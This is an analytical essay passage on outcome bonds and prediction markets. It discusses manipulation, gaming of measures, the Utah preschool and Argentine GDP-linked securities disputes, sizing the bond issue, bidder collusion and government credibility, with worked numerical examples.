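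Some traders can influence an outcome in either direction. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) models two traders, Alice and Bob, who trade one after the other and then each cast a vote that helps determine the market's payout. If Bob is likely enough to trade, Alice sets a price that lets both of them profit, and Bob votes the same way as she does, whatever he privately believes. Her price then reveals very little of what she knows. In one example, this happens whenever Bob has more than about a 5 per cent chance of trading. A bond on a whole city's crime rate is much less exposed to this kind of manipulation than one on a decision that a few officials control.

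### The Policy Analysis Market

In 2003, fears of manipulation and sabotage helped to end the Policy Analysis Market, a prediction market funded by the US Defense Department's research arm, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). According to *Best Guess* (Klarreich, 2003), the market would have let people bet on matters such as Syria's future gross domestic product or political instability in Iran. Its website also invited participants to suggest further topics.

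Critics described the Policy Analysis Market as a market in terrorism. The economist Rajiv Sethi recalls concerns that terrorists might profit by betting on their own attacks, or might mislead intelligence agencies by betting against attacks they were planning. Both parties in Congress immediately opposed the project, and Hanson's *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive* records that it ended suddenly on 29 July amid a media storm. Admiral John Poindexter, who led the office responsible, lost his job.

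Rasooly and Rozzi point out that the market would not have let traders bet on where or when terrorists would strike. This considerably weakens both concerns but doesn't remove them, because a large attack could still have moved the price of a contract on a country's political stability, and the attackers would have known about it first. The economist Joseph Stiglitz warned at the time that manipulating a market with few participants could create a false sense of security, and the Manifold experiment supports that worry. The market never opened, so nobody knows whether it would have attracted terrorists or produced useful forecasts.

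### Tampering with a Bitcoin contract

Much better evidence comes from a less alarming market. In February 2026 Polymarket launched a contract that paid $1 if the price of Bitcoin was higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, found that large orders for Bitcoin itself then began to arrive in the last ten seconds of each window. On Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, the imbalance between buying and selling in those seconds rose by about 50 per cent. Part of the resulting price change reversed within another ten seconds, which suggests the orders didn't reflect real news.

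Dai and colleagues classed about 1,600 windows as manipulated because the final burst of orders was unusually large. When the burst in these windows went against a side priced as at least 90 per cent likely to win, that side lost 34 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent in normal windows. In two months, 821 of about 243,000 accounts made $8.2 million from the manipulated windows, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million. The researchers identified the manipulators by their profits, so they can't prove what any individual trader intended. They reject hedging as an explanation because many of the orders arrived when the contract was nearly decided and its sellers had almost nothing left to hedge.

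In August, Polymarket began to settle the contract on an average price, which it soon calculated over the final 60 seconds. The suspicious orders largely disappeared. A group of 921 accounts had made $7.4 million from manipulated windows in the 79 days before the change, and the same accounts made $8,000 in the 79 days after it.

Trading in the contracts was much smaller than in the market that settled them. In a typical window, traders exchanged about 105,000 one-dollar contracts on Polymarket and $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance. A modest bet can therefore give traders a reason to tamper with something much larger if a small change at the right moment decides the result.

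Horesh's crime bonds have some protection, because crime must stay below the target for a sustained period, such as a year. How much protection depends on the exact terms. If crime has to be below the target in every month, a saboteur can spoil the year by causing one bad month. If the terms use the year's average, a rise in one month's crime raises the average by only a twelfth as much. Neither rule protects against tampering with the crime statistics.

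### Removing the reward for harm

In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) looked for ways to pay for forecasts without giving anyone a reason to cause a bad outcome. Wüthrich and colleagues illustrate the problem with the example of a software company that asks its employees whether a product will be ready on time. An employee who forecasts a delay may then cause one to earn the reward.

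One solution is to pay every forecaster extra if the goal is met. Suppose a city offers £1,000 to each person who correctly forecasts that crime won't halve. It could also promise every forecaster £1,000 if crime does halve, whatever they predicted. Someone who forecast failure then receives £1,000 either way and has nothing to gain from sabotage. They still have a reason to forecast honestly, because the extra payment doesn't depend on their forecast.

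The promise is expensive because any of the forecasters might be able to do harm, so the city has to make it to all of them. With 200 forecasters, success would cost the city an extra £200,000. Shi and colleagues show that with n forecasters, the sponsor may have to pay up to n times as much as it would if none of them could affect the outcome. A sponsor might be able to afford this for a panel of ten experts, but hardly for an open market with thousands of traders.

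Outcome bonds pay only on success, so people who only own them have an incentive to help the goal succeed. The issuer could therefore remove much of the reward for harming the goal by banning short sales, at no direct cost.

### What a short-selling ban does to the price

A ban on short selling also keeps the views of many people who expect failure out of the price. Suppose half the traders think crime has a 60 per cent chance of halving and the other half think the chance is 20 per cent. If both groups can trade freely and have similar amounts of money, the price might settle near £4. Without short selling, the pessimists can only sell bonds they own. The optimists may then end up with all the bonds, and the price will be close to £6.

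A ban on short selling makes the price less useful as a warning, which is its best use. Someone who learns that a programme is failing but owns no bonds can't profit from the news, so the price may stay high until the holders find out. A ban also protects the security firm that pushed the price from £5 to £6, because only existing owners can sell to it. Deck and colleagues let their traders create new shares partly because they suspected that a fixed supply had kept prices too high in earlier experiments.

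Reinstein and Song found that short selling can make an informed investor more honest. In the example of the strong or weak programme, the investor could make 50p a bond by buying at £3.50 and promoting a weak programme. The investor could instead sell short at £3.50, let the city cancel the programme and buy back at £1, making £2.50. The city then learns the truth and needs to promise only a very small chance of running the programme anyway. It can't drop that promise entirely, because an investor who knew the programme was strong could also make £2.50 by selling short and getting it cancelled.

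A ban would leave other routes open too. A company that runs the crime programme and owns 100,000 bonds worth £6 each could quietly sell them all and suspend the programme. When the price fell to £2, it could buy them back and restart the work. If the price then returned to £6, the company would have its original bonds and an extra £400,000, without having borrowed anything. The issuer could make this harder by requiring anyone who runs a large programme to announce sales in advance.

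Outsiders could also offer bets on failure without the issuer's permission. Dai and colleagues report that monthly trading on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket reached about $24 billion in April 2026. If either listed a contract on the city's crime rate, a saboteur could buy the side that pays when crime stays high. A saboteur could do the same in the parallel prediction market that might help officials interpret bond prices.

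A limit on short positions looks more sensible than a complete ban. If nobody could borrow more than 10,000 crime bonds, a saboteur who cut the chance of success by 40 percentage points would make at most £40,000 by shorting them. Many small traders could still act on bad news. The limit would work only if the issuer could identify the people behind each account. It would offer little protection where £40,000 was enough to pay for serious harm.

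### Harmful ways to succeed

Bondholders can also do harm while achieving the goal. Holders of crime bonds might hire guards who intimidate teenagers, pay likely offenders to move to the next town, or lobby for very long prison sentences. One reader of Horesh's blog imagined gangsters who buy cheap bonds on keeping Singapore's pavements free of chewing gum and then attack the teenagers who spit it out. The reader also feared that money from a bond against kidnapping would go to kidnappers, who could set their own price for stopping.

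Horesh replied that the law already forbids the worst of these methods. He expected competition to favour cheaper ones, such as better litter bins, and pointed out that polluters and kidnappers can extort money under existing policies too. These are fair points, but a large, public reward for fewer kidnappings could make the threat of kidnapping more valuable. Paying kidnappers to stop might also be the cheapest method in the short run, and a bondholder who plans to sell next year may not care what happens after that.

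Horesh would deal with harmful methods that are legal and foreseeable by adding conditions to the bonds' terms, so that the issuer doesn't redeem the bonds if somebody uses one of these methods. He admits that unforeseen methods are the main difficulty. For those, he suggests that the government first try to persuade or shame the bondholders, then buy back some of the bonds, and as a last resort change the law.

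Buying back bonds could easily reward people who cause harm. If the city bought 300,000 bonds at £6 from a company whose guards were harassing teenagers, the company would receive £1.8 million and might well make a profit. The remaining bonds would still pay £10 each, so their price would fall only if traders expected less work to reduce crime. Changing the law would stop the harassment directly, but investors who expected the government to forbid successful methods later would bid less at the auction.

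A proviso that cancels the whole issue when anyone breaks a rule also lets short sellers profit from breaking that rule. Someone who had sold 100,000 borrowed bonds at £6 each could break it, make every bond worthless and keep the £600,000, while innocent holders lost their whole investment. Cancelling only the offender's bonds would be safer, although the offender could sell them first or hire someone who owned none to break the rule.

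## Can the outcome be measured well enough to pay on it?

Bondholders can collect £10 million from the city without halving crime, even if they break no rules and harm nobody. The city pays when the settlement measure reaches its target, which can happen for reasons that have little to do with the goal.

### Crime and the crime figures

Suppose a city has 100,000 crimes a year and victims report half of them, so the police record 50,000. If residents lose faith in the police and report only a quarter, recorded crime halves and the bonds pay out, even though just as many crimes took place. Conversely, if a programme halves the number of crimes and persuades every victim to come forward, the police still record 50,000 and the bondholders get nothing.

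The victim surveys that Horesh prefers avoid this problem, but they miss murders, and household surveys also miss thefts from shops. Their results also depend partly on chance, because they cover only a sample of residents. Suppose 20 per cent of residents were victims of crime before the bond issue, so the target is 10 per cent. If the true figure falls only to 10.5 per cent, a survey of 2,000 people has about a 23 per cent chance of finding 10 per cent or less. Horesh's bonds have no deadline, so the surveys would continue. If the city ran one every year and the true figure stayed at 10.5 per cent, it would have about a 73 per cent chance of paying the full £10 million within five years.

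Interviewing 20,000 people each time would cut that chance to about 5 per cent. The city could limit the cost by ordering the large survey only after a small one had met the target.

### Goodhart and Campbell

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The number of crimes reported to the police may follow the true number fairly closely while nobody gains from changing it. Once £10 million depends on the reported number, a bondholder could profit by making crimes harder to report, for example by paying for a reporting website with forty compulsory questions.

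Writing about the evaluation of social programmes in the 1970s, the psychologist Donald Campbell similarly argued that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more likely it is to distort the activity it monitors. For example, police officers who discourage victims from reporting burglaries make the crime figures less accurate and do their own job worse. Outright tampering, like the Bitcoin trades described earlier, is the most blatant form of this corruption.

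### How a measure fails

People tend to neglect whatever the measure leaves out. If the city's survey asks about burglary and assault but not online fraud, bondholders gain nothing from fighting fraud, and they would profit if the police moved detectives from fraud to burglary. McHugh, Sinclair and Roy, critics of social impact bonds, argue that these contracts reduce complicated social conditions to whatever is easy to measure. Horesh's own blog post *Lies, damned lies, and policymaking* (2010) quotes a doctor on a medical version of the problem, in which her colleagues order routine tests and then prescribe drugs to correct any abnormal numbers, though the drugs may do little for the patient.

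Providers may also choose the easiest cases. An article in The Conversation about an Australian trial of social impact bonds warns that employment services can make money from people who would have found work anyway, while "parking" the most disadvantaged. McHugh and colleagues cite a scheme in Bern, Switzerland, that gives priority to the asylum seekers and migrants with the best job prospects.

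An outcome bond covers the whole city, so its holders can't remove difficult cases from the figures, but they can still ignore those cases. Suppose the city has 80,000 thefts and 20,000 assaults a year. Bondholders could halve the total by cutting thefts to 30,000 and doing nothing about assaults. If the terms counted each assault as ten thefts, even eliminating theft would not halve the weighted total. What bondholders worked on would depend largely on the weights, so the city would have to choose them carefully.

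Holders can also move a problem somewhere the measure doesn't cover, such as burglars to the next town or costs to another budget. An article in The Conversation describes a hypothetical bond that shifts costs from Australia's federal government to a state, while another shifts them back. Both deals look profitable to the governments and investors involved, but society gains nothing. A target for the whole country would deal with both kinds of displacement, unless the problem crosses the border.

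Success may also last only as long as the measuring period. Suppose a lasting reduction in crime would cost £6 million, while hiring enough guards to suppress crime for one year would cost £3 million. A company that owned every bond would hire the guards, collect £10 million and then dismiss them. If crime had to stay low for three years, the guards would cost £9 million and the lasting reduction would be cheaper. But the longer test delays payment by two years, which at 5 per cent interest makes the bonds worth about 9 per cent less at the outset.

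Official statistics change after publication too. A city might pay out in March because it recorded 49,800 crimes, below its target of 50,000, then learn in June that the correct figure was 50,600. It could hardly recover the money from thousands of former bondholders. The bond's terms therefore have to specify which release of the figures counts, and waiting for a more reliable release delays payment.

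The people who check the result may depend on whoever pays them. The Conversation compares them to the rating agencies that misjudged complex investments before the 2008 financial crisis. An evaluator paid by investors has a reason to overstate success, and one paid by the government has a reason to understate it. The city could reduce this bias by setting the fee and method before the auction and choosing the evaluator at random from a list that both sides accept. The evaluator and its staff should also not own any of the bonds. The list may have few names, since the article reports a shortage of people who understand both statistics and social services.

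### Paying for luck

Even a perfect measure doesn't show whether the bondholders caused a fall in crime. In the crime example, crime has a 10 per cent chance of halving even if nobody does any work, so on average £1 million of the promised £10 million pays for luck.

A competitive auction can return that money to the city only if bidders judge the odds correctly. If the true chance of meeting the target by luck were 40 per cent and bidders thought it was 10 per cent, the city would receive £1 million and expect to pay out £4 million. Social impact bonds usually have no such auction, so officials have to allow for luck when they negotiate the terms.

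Luck also affects incentives. If crime already had an 80 per cent chance of halving, the bondholders' work could add at most 20 percentage points to that chance, worth £2 million to them as a group. They would not pay for a £3 million programme, even if it made halving certain. Bad luck can also leave them unpaid for useful work, for example if a recession raises crime everywhere but their work keeps the rise much smaller in their city.

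### Comparison groups

One way to separate the programme's effect from luck is to base payment on the difference in outcomes between the city and similar cities without the programme. In the examples below, crime starts at 100 everywhere. A bond with an absolute target pays if the city's crime falls to 50, while a bond with a relative target pays if the city's crime is at least 50 points below the level in similar cities.

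| What happens | Crime in the city | Crime in similar cities | Absolute target | Relative target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime falls everywhere and the programme does nothing | 48 | 48 | Pays | Doesn't pay |
| The programme works during a national crime wave | 70 | 120 | Doesn't pay | Pays |
| The programme works in ordinary times | 50 | 100 | Pays | Pays |
| The programme only moves crime to those cities | 75 | 125 | Doesn't pay | Pays |

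The relative target works better in the first two cases but worse in the last, because each crime that moves to a comparison city counts twice, once as a fall in the target city and once as a rise in the comparison city. It also gives bondholders a reason to want more crime in the comparison cities. Those cities should therefore be too far away for burglars to travel to.

A lottery gives a much more reliable comparison where a programme serves individuals. Feller and Liebman (2014), in *The Economics and Econometrics of Social Impact Bonds*, describe contracts on which they advised American states. In New York State, for example, the government randomly chose which high-risk men leaving prison to refer to a job-training provider, so the provider could not select easy cases.

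Some of the men referred never turn up, and some of the others get the service anyway. Feller and Liebman correct for this with a simple ratio:

effect per person served = difference in outcomes ÷ difference in the share served

Suppose 40 per cent of the referred men reoffend, compared with 45 per cent of the others, and 60 per cent of the referred men receive the training, compared with 10 per cent of the others. Dividing the 5-point difference in reoffending by the difference in training rates, 0.5, gives an estimated reduction of 10 percentage points for each man served. If half of the others had received the training, the divisor would be only 0.1, and an error of one point in measuring the difference in reoffending would become an error of ten points in the estimated effect. The contracts therefore specify a backup method in advance.

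This approach is rarely possible for the broad goals that Horesh thinks suit his bonds best. A government can't randomly choose half the people in a country to benefit from lower crime, and other countries differ in too many ways to be a reliable comparison. Nuclear peace and a stable climate affect the whole world, so they leave no comparison group at all.

### All-or-nothing and graded payment

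Delegates at the OECD asked Horesh why his bonds pay a lump sum instead of regular payments that depend on the level of pollution. They worried that the risk of an all-or-nothing bond would limit trading. In *Arguing for and against Social Policy Bonds*, he agrees but says refinements can come later. He adds that an issuer could sell separate all-or-nothing bonds with different targets on the same scale.

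The city could, for example, replace its £10 million issue with five issues of £2 million each.

| Fall in crime | One issue with a target of 50% | Five issues with targets of 30, 35, 40, 45 and 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | £0 | £0 |
| 32% | £0 | £2 million |
| 49% | £0 | £8 million |
| 50% | £10 million | £10 million |

With the single issue, the last percentage point is worth £10 million, so bondholders have a strong reason to get it by any available means. Using five issues reduces that to £2 million, makes survey errors matter less, and gives bondholders some payment for a large fall that narrowly misses the main target.

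The disadvantage is that smaller falls are more likely to happen by chance. Feller and Liebman say that governments usually pay nothing below a minimum result, so that they can plausibly say the programme made a difference. Payments then rise with performance up to a limit. A New York City contract to reduce reoffending among young people in the Rikers Island jail offered $4.8 million for a fall of 8.5 per cent and up to $11.7 million for a fall of 20 per cent.

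Trading partly addresses the delegates' worry about risk, because holders can sell early, but the buyer still risks getting nothing instead of £10 million. Graded targets therefore look better for crime or pollution, where partial success is valuable. A single target makes more sense for eradicating a disease, because the disease can spread again if it survives in one region.

### The Utah preschool contract

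In 2013 the investment bank Goldman Sachs and the investor J.B. Pritzker agreed to provide $7 million for preschool places in Utah. They would get their money back if children the programme had identified as likely to need special education managed without it, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Pay for Success Is Working in Utah*. GO Lab's *INDIGO POJ 0082*, a project record kept by Oxford University researchers, says the contract tracked only children who scored 70 or less on a picture vocabulary test.

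The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Utah Preschool Program Yields First ‘Pay for Success’ Payout* (2015) reports that the investment covered 595 children in the first group. The contract counted 110 of them as likely to need special education because their scores were low. After a year of preschool, only one of the 110 needed it, and Goldman received about $260,000 for the other 109.

That payment assumed that all 110 children would have needed special education without the programme. Nine early-education experts reviewed the results for the New York Times and found that Goldman had overstated the effect on the children, according to K-12 Dive. The experts also said that even the best-funded preschools had come nowhere near a 99 per cent success rate, according to the Chicago Reporter's *Investors earn max initial payment from Chicago's social impact bond*. The evaluation had no control group,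 so Utah couldn't settle the argument.

The contract paid 95 per cent of the estimated saving, according to the blog article *Pay for preschool success* (2015). A payment of $260,000 for 109 children therefore implies a saving of about $2,500 a year for each child who avoided special education. The true number who would have needed special education is unknown, so the table shows how large the mistake could be for three possible numbers.

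| Children of the 110 who would have needed special education without preschool | Children who avoided it because of preschool | Public saving that year | Payment to Goldman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 109 | $274,000 | $260,000 |
| 50 | 49 | $123,000 | $260,000 |
| 20 | 19 | $48,000 | $260,000 |

The payment is the same in every row. Based on that year's special-education costs alone, the public saved more than it paid only if at least 105 of the 110 children would otherwise have needed the service. The calculation leaves out other benefits of preschool, including any gains for the 485 children whom the contract didn't track.

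*Pay for preschool success* reports that six of those 485 needed special education, or 1.2 per cent, compared with 0.9 per cent of the supposedly high-risk group. The numbers are too small to establish why the high-risk group did no worse. Preschool may have helped those children enormously, but a simpler explanation is that the vocabulary test poorly predicted who would need special education, perhaps because some three-year-olds with low scores spoke little English at home.

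Utah could have avoided much of the dispute by offering places by lottery and comparing the children who won with those who lost. A tradeable bond on the number of children in special education wouldn't solve the problem by itself, because its holders would also profit if schools refused help to children who needed it.

### Argentina's growth-linked securities

The Utah dispute was about what would have happened without the programme. In Argentina, investors and the government disagreed about what the official figures meant.

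Argentina issued securities in 2005 and 2010, as part of a restructuring of its debt, that paid holders extra when the economy did well. They had no principal to repay, and investors could trade them separately from Argentina's other debt. Under the terms set out in the Court of Appeal's *Palladian Partners LP & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Anor* (2024), Argentina paid for each year in which gross domestic product (GDP) was above a listed level and had grown faster than a listed rate. The payment was 5 per cent of the amount by which GDP exceeded the listed level, so it rose with GDP, but holders got nothing for a year in which growth fell even slightly short of the listed rate. Total payments over the life of the securities were limited to 48 per cent of their face value.

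Argentina's statistics agency, INDEC, originally measured output at 1993 prices. In March 2014 it switched to 2004 prices and a more modern method. Under the new method, the economy had grown by 2.93 per cent in 2013. This was below the listed rate of 3.22 per cent, so the government announced that it owed nothing.

INDEC never published full-year growth for 2013 at 1993 prices, but the High Court's *Palladian v Republic of Argentina* (2020) notes that its monthly activity index pointed to 4.91 per cent. Investors said that the terms required Argentina to adjust the listed rate as well. For each year, Argentina had to multiply the listed level of GDP by the ratio of GDP under the new method to GDP under the old one. The adjusted growth test is then

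adjusted rate = (1 + listed rate) × (1 + growth under new method) ÷ (1 + growth under old method) − 1

With these figures, the adjusted threshold is 1.0322 × 1.0293 ÷ 1.0491 − 1, or about 1.3 per cent. Guillermo Nielsen, who had led the debt restructuring for Argentina, put it at about 1.38 per cent. Growth of 2.93 per cent is well above both figures. On the investors' reading, the economy passes the adjusted test exactly when growth under the old method exceeds the original 3.22 per cent, so a change of method can't affect whether Argentina pays.

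Argentina argued that it should adjust the whole list only once, with a single ratio. That ratio would cancel out of the growth rate and leave the test at 3.22 per cent. Argentina also pointed out that the investors' reading tied payments to an outdated method until the 2030s, and that no statistical agency had ever kept such a series going. The Court of Appeal found that the wording clearly supported the investors' reading, and thought that continuing the old figures would not be unduly difficult or expensive.

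The judgment left Argentina owing about €1.3 billion to all holders. The UK Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal, according to Bloomberg's *Argentina Rejected by UK Top Court in $1.5 Billion Bond Case* (2024). In July 2026 the analyst Sebastián Maril was still urging the government to borrow the money to pay, according to Noticias y Protagonistas' *Sebastián Maril* (2026). A separate case in New York concerns at least $5 billion in further payments. A judge allowed the securities' trustee to continue with it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Argentina Fails to Stop Suit Over GDP-Linked Securities Payments* (2025).

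The English courts did not decide whether Argentina had acted in bad faith. Argentina had an honest reason to change its method, because the International Monetary Fund had concluded that the old figures overstated GDP and pressed for a change. But when a government's debt payments depend on a statistic, it can benefit from making that statistic more accurate, and investors will find it hard to tell whether a change that saves it money is honest. The choice of method can make a large difference. Growth in 2008 was 6.76 per cent at 1993 prices and 3.10 per cent at 2004 prices, according to the Court of Appeal. In 2016, INDEC also revised its new growth figure for 2013 down to 2.3 per cent.

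A thirty-year crime bond would almost certainly face the same difficulty. If the city added online fraud to its victim survey, measured crime might jump without any change in people's lives. The terms should therefore require the city to keep asking the original questions, even after it adopts a better survey for other purposes. Proposals from 2004 for GDP-linked bonds, mentioned in the judgment, would have kept the old method going in this way or ignored revisions after a fixed date. Bondholders would then be working towards a somewhat dated definition of crime, but one that everyone knew.

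### Are broad measures harder to game?

Horesh accepts that people can meet a target without achieving its purpose. He argues in *Lies, damned lies, and policymaking* that this is an even bigger problem under existing policy, which relies on narrow indicators such as the number of medical tests or the length of hospital waiting lists. He would pay for broad outcomes that matter directly to people, and says issuers should choose measures that are the goal itself or very closely tied to it.

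Governments use narrow indicators and are still adding more. Eldridge (2026), in *The Devil Is in the DLIs*, discusses the indicators that the US State Department needs for health agreements with more than 30 countries, and warns that poor design or measurement could disrupt patients' care. But a hospital manager with a waiting-list target may have a bonus or a promotion at stake, while the holders of the crime bonds stand to gain £10 million. By Campbell's reasoning, the larger reward should create more pressure to distort the measure, so an outcome bond needs a better measure than an ordinary policy target.

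Broad measures help against several kinds of gaming. A hospital can shorten its waiting list by removing names, but raising national life expectancy requires delaying many deaths. Because life expectancy includes everyone, choosing easy patients or moving them between hospitals wouldn't raise it. However, it doesn't measure pain or disability, so bondholders might neglect both.

Using a broad measure gives much less protection against decisions by the organisation that compiles the figures. GDP is about as broad as a statistic can be, yet one agency's change of method eliminated a payment of more than a billion euros. Horesh dislikes GDP as a measure of well-being and would probably not have chosen it, but any index of health, crime or the environment also depends on someone's definitions and weights.

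Broad measures also respond to more causes outside the bondholders' control. Life expectancy may rise because of a mild winter or a new drug from abroad, and a whole country rarely has a good comparison group. Thirty years of nuclear peace would be very hard to fake, but nobody could be sure whether the bondholders had contributed to it.

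## How much should be promised, and would investors believe the promise?

A city that can measure crime reliably still has to decide how large a reward to offer for halving it. The £2 million programme in the crime example raises the chance of success by 50 percentage points, so it raises the bonds' value by half their total redemption value. A company that owns every bond and pays for the programme therefore profits only if the total redemption value is more than £4 million. A company with half the bonds needs a total above £8 million, and one with a tenth needs more than £40 million.

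### Why a small trial would fail

Hanson objected in his 2001 email that an issuer would have to offer extremely large sums to make a measurable difference to a goal such as cleaner air across a region. He saw no point in trying a small amount first. If a cautious city sold only £1 million of crime bonds, the £2 million programme would raise their value by £500,000, and even someone who owned every bond would lose £1.5 million by running it. Nobody would run the programme, and the city might conclude that outcome bonds are useless, although a £10 million issue could have succeeded.

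Hanson advised starting with very small goals, but Horesh grants that simpler policies would work for most of those. Horesh also fears that using the bonds for small goals would lead people to see them as an elaborate way of enriching financial intermediaries, which would taint the idea for the goals that need it.

A government can therefore get useful evidence only by risking a lot of money. This is probably as big a reason why nobody has issued the bonds as politicians' reluctance to give up control. Horesh suggests in his *Epilogue* that another reason is political: neither the right nor the left seems attracted to the bonds, though using markets to pursue social goals ought to appeal to both.

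### Does it cost more to promise too much?

Horesh thinks issuers can afford to be generous. In a draft chapter on World Peace Bonds, posted on his blog alongside *Why we must target outcomes* (2025), he imagines 1,000 bonds that each pay $1 billion once a measure of conflict has halved. If they sell for $100 million each, the backers' net cost is $900 billion. If the backers did not know the cost and issued 10,000 bonds instead, Horesh expects investors to bid about $910 million for each, leaving the net cost unchanged.

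The crime bonds partly support this. With a £40 million issue and a 60 per cent chance of success, the city expects to pay out £24 million. A single buyer who had to compete for the bonds would pay £22 million for them, keeping back £2 million for the programme. The city's average net cost is £2 million, the same as with a £10 million issue.

| Total redemption value | Bid from a sole buyer facing competition | City's average net cost | City's net cost if crime halves | Average net cost if the bonds sell for £1 each and the programme still goes ahead |
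|---|---|---|---|---|
| £10 million | £4 million | £2 million | £6 million | £5 million |
| £20 million | £10 million | £2 million | £10 million | £10 million |
| £40 million | £22 million | £2 million | £18 million | £20 million |

But the larger issue is a much bigger gamble for the city. With £40 million of bonds, it loses £18 million if crime halves and gains £22 million if it doesn't. This risk doesn't appear in Horesh's figures because they assume success is certain. If work on peace had a 60 per cent chance of succeeding, a price of $100 million a bond in the smaller issue would imply that the work cost $500 billion. Investors would then bid $550 million for each of the 10,000 bonds in the larger issue, and the backers would pay a net $4.5 trillion if peace came, five times Horesh's figure.

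If the city promises too much, it can also end up paying for work that isn't worth doing. Suppose the company could spend another £3 million to raise the chance of halving crime from 60 to 70 per cent, and the city values halving crime at £10 million. The extra ten points are worth £1 million to the city. They are worth the same to the owner of a £10 million issue, who wouldn't spend the money, but they are worth £4 million to the owner of a £40 million issue, who would. Bidders would allow for the extra spending, so the city's average net cost would rise from £2 million to £5 million.

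When one company will own all the bonds, the size of the issue should therefore about equal the goal's value to the issuer. This is close to Horesh's starting point, the most that the backers would pay for the outcome. If several holders will share the bonds, the issue has to be larger to get the same work done.

Finding a sole buyer gets harder as the issue grows. The company that wins the £40 million issue spends £24 million on bonds and work, with a 40 per cent chance of losing all of it. In *Thinking about the long term* (2026), Horesh predicts that a single contractor would want a huge premium to pursue a goal that could take decades, and would more likely refuse. He considers setting up a company to pursue the goal and selling shares in it. This would spread the risk and make every shareholder bear part of the cost of the work, which bondholders can avoid. Horesh rejects the idea because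 the directors would have to judge every project themselves, and the company would be too large for anyone to take over if they judged badly. That is a real drawback, but free riding by bondholders looks worse when a goal depends on one expensive programme.

### When few people can do the work

The table's third column holds only if several rival bidders could each run the programme. Hanson gave the example of a town where a single factory causes the pollution. If the town issues too few bonds, nothing happens, and if it issues too many, the factory cleans up but receives far more than it needed.

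Suppose cleaning up costs the factory £2 million, and the town issues £10 million of bonds. An outside investor who bought them all would still have to pay the factory to act. If the two split the £8 million surplus equally, the investor would keep £4 million, so it would bid no more than that for the bonds. The factory can therefore win them for just over £4 million, spend £2 million on the cleanup and collect £10 million. The town's net cost is about £6 million. If the town issued £40 million of bonds instead, the same equal split would raise its net cost to about £21 million, although the cleanup would still cost only £2 million.

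Hanson warned that choosing the amount would be open to corruption. The factory's owners have reason to exaggerate the cost of cleaning up and to lobby for a larger bond issue. They could also pollute more beforehand to make the target easier to reach. Hanson added that officials might never find out whether they had offered too much, because the bonds work only when active holders know things that others don't.

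Collusion can create the same problem even when several companies could do the work. Suppose two security firms can run the crime programme. If they compete for the £10 million issue, the price rises to £4 million. If they agree that one will bid £1 million and share the profit with the other, they make £3 million between them, and the city's average net cost rises from £2 million to £5 million. Jones and Kovacic (2019) explain in *Fighting Supplier Collusion in Public Procurement* that governments already struggle with such agreements among their suppliers.

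OECD delegates raised a version of this objection with Horesh, asking why polluters who are few enough to overcome free riding wouldn't also collude to buy the bonds cheaply. He answers in *Arguing for and against Social Policy Bonds* that anyone can bid, so polluters won't be able to collude until the auction is over, when collusion helps the issuer.

Outsiders do make collusion harder. The consultancy Fideres explains that bidders outside a cartel can profit by buying underpriced bonds at auction and reselling them. Yet a 2017 complaint alleged collusion in auctions of US Treasury bonds, which investors can value far more easily than a bond on crime. Outsiders who haven't heard of the £2 million programme will think £1 is a fair price for a crime bond. Those who have may still need to hire one of the two firms, and the firms can agree to charge a high fee.

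The design of the auction can help against collusion. Klemperer (2002) found that auctions in which bidders openly raise the price are very vulnerable to collusion and tend to deter newcomers. He considers adding a final round of sealed bids, in which a cartel member could break the agreement before rivals could respond. A city could also refuse to sell below a reserve price, but to set one it would have to know roughly what the work was worth, which is what it hoped to learn from the auction.

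Another option is to start with a modest issue and add to it if nothing happens. Horesh sees that this could encourage bondholders to wait. The sole owner of a £5 million issue would gain £500,000 by running the crime programme now, but £3 million by running it after the city had doubled the redemption value. Horesh therefore prefers selling more bonds on the same terms, which existing holders would have to pay for, to raising the redemption value. That should work when new buyers might step in, but the polluting factory could wait until the town had issued enough bonds to suit it.

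### A promise that outlasts the government

Horesh's favourite goals take decades, so the politicians who issue the bonds will rarely be in office when payment is due. Horesh argued in his 2000 article that the bonds would guarantee stable objectives, and that holders wouldn't need to fear a change of government. He also wrote that governments would have to give assurances about their future behaviour. Investors could rely on the stability only if they believed those assurances.

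Small doubts build up over time. If investors see a 2 per cent chance each year that a government will abandon a thirty-year bond, they see only a 55 per cent chance of the promise being kept for the full term. Leaving interest aside, the sole owner who needed an issue above £4 million to justify the £2 million programme now needs one above £7.3 million. A government could make the issue larger, but then a later government would have more to gain by refusing to pay.

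A government could also escape some of its obligation without openly defaulting, by delaying certification, revising the statistic as Argentina did, or letting inflation shrink the debt. At 3 per cent inflation, £10 paid in thirty years buys what £4.12 buys today. In *Social Policy Bonds and their variants* (2021), Horesh suggests linking the payout to inflation, which would remove the temptation to rely on inflation.

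Horesh also proposes keeping the redemption money in escrow, an account that a third party controls until the terms allow payment. He expects governments and bodies like the United Nations to be credible enough without escrow, since they would want investors to trust their later issues. The long dispute over Argentina's growth-linked securities suggests that this is too optimistic for some governments. He thinks philanthropists would need escrow and should probably pick shorter goals, such as five years of peace in the Middle East instead of thirty years of peace everywhere. If war broke out, the money could stay in the account until the region had been at peace for five years. If the bonds expired first, the philanthropists could take the money back.

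If a city keeps £10 million in an escrow account earning 4 per cent instead of repaying debt at 5 per cent, it loses £100,000 a year, or £3 million over thirty years, which is more than the crime programme costs. Escrow might still be worthwhile if it persuaded investors that a doubtful promise was nearly certain to be kept. But an escrow agent can only protect the money, not stop a government from changing the survey or closing a youth service that the bondholders were counting on.

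Horesh also mentions a fund that anyone can add to, with each bond paying a fixed share of the fund's final balance. This might suit a popular cause, but the bond price would then rise with expected donations as well as with progress, so officials would find it even harder to interpret.

### Paying twice for the same goal

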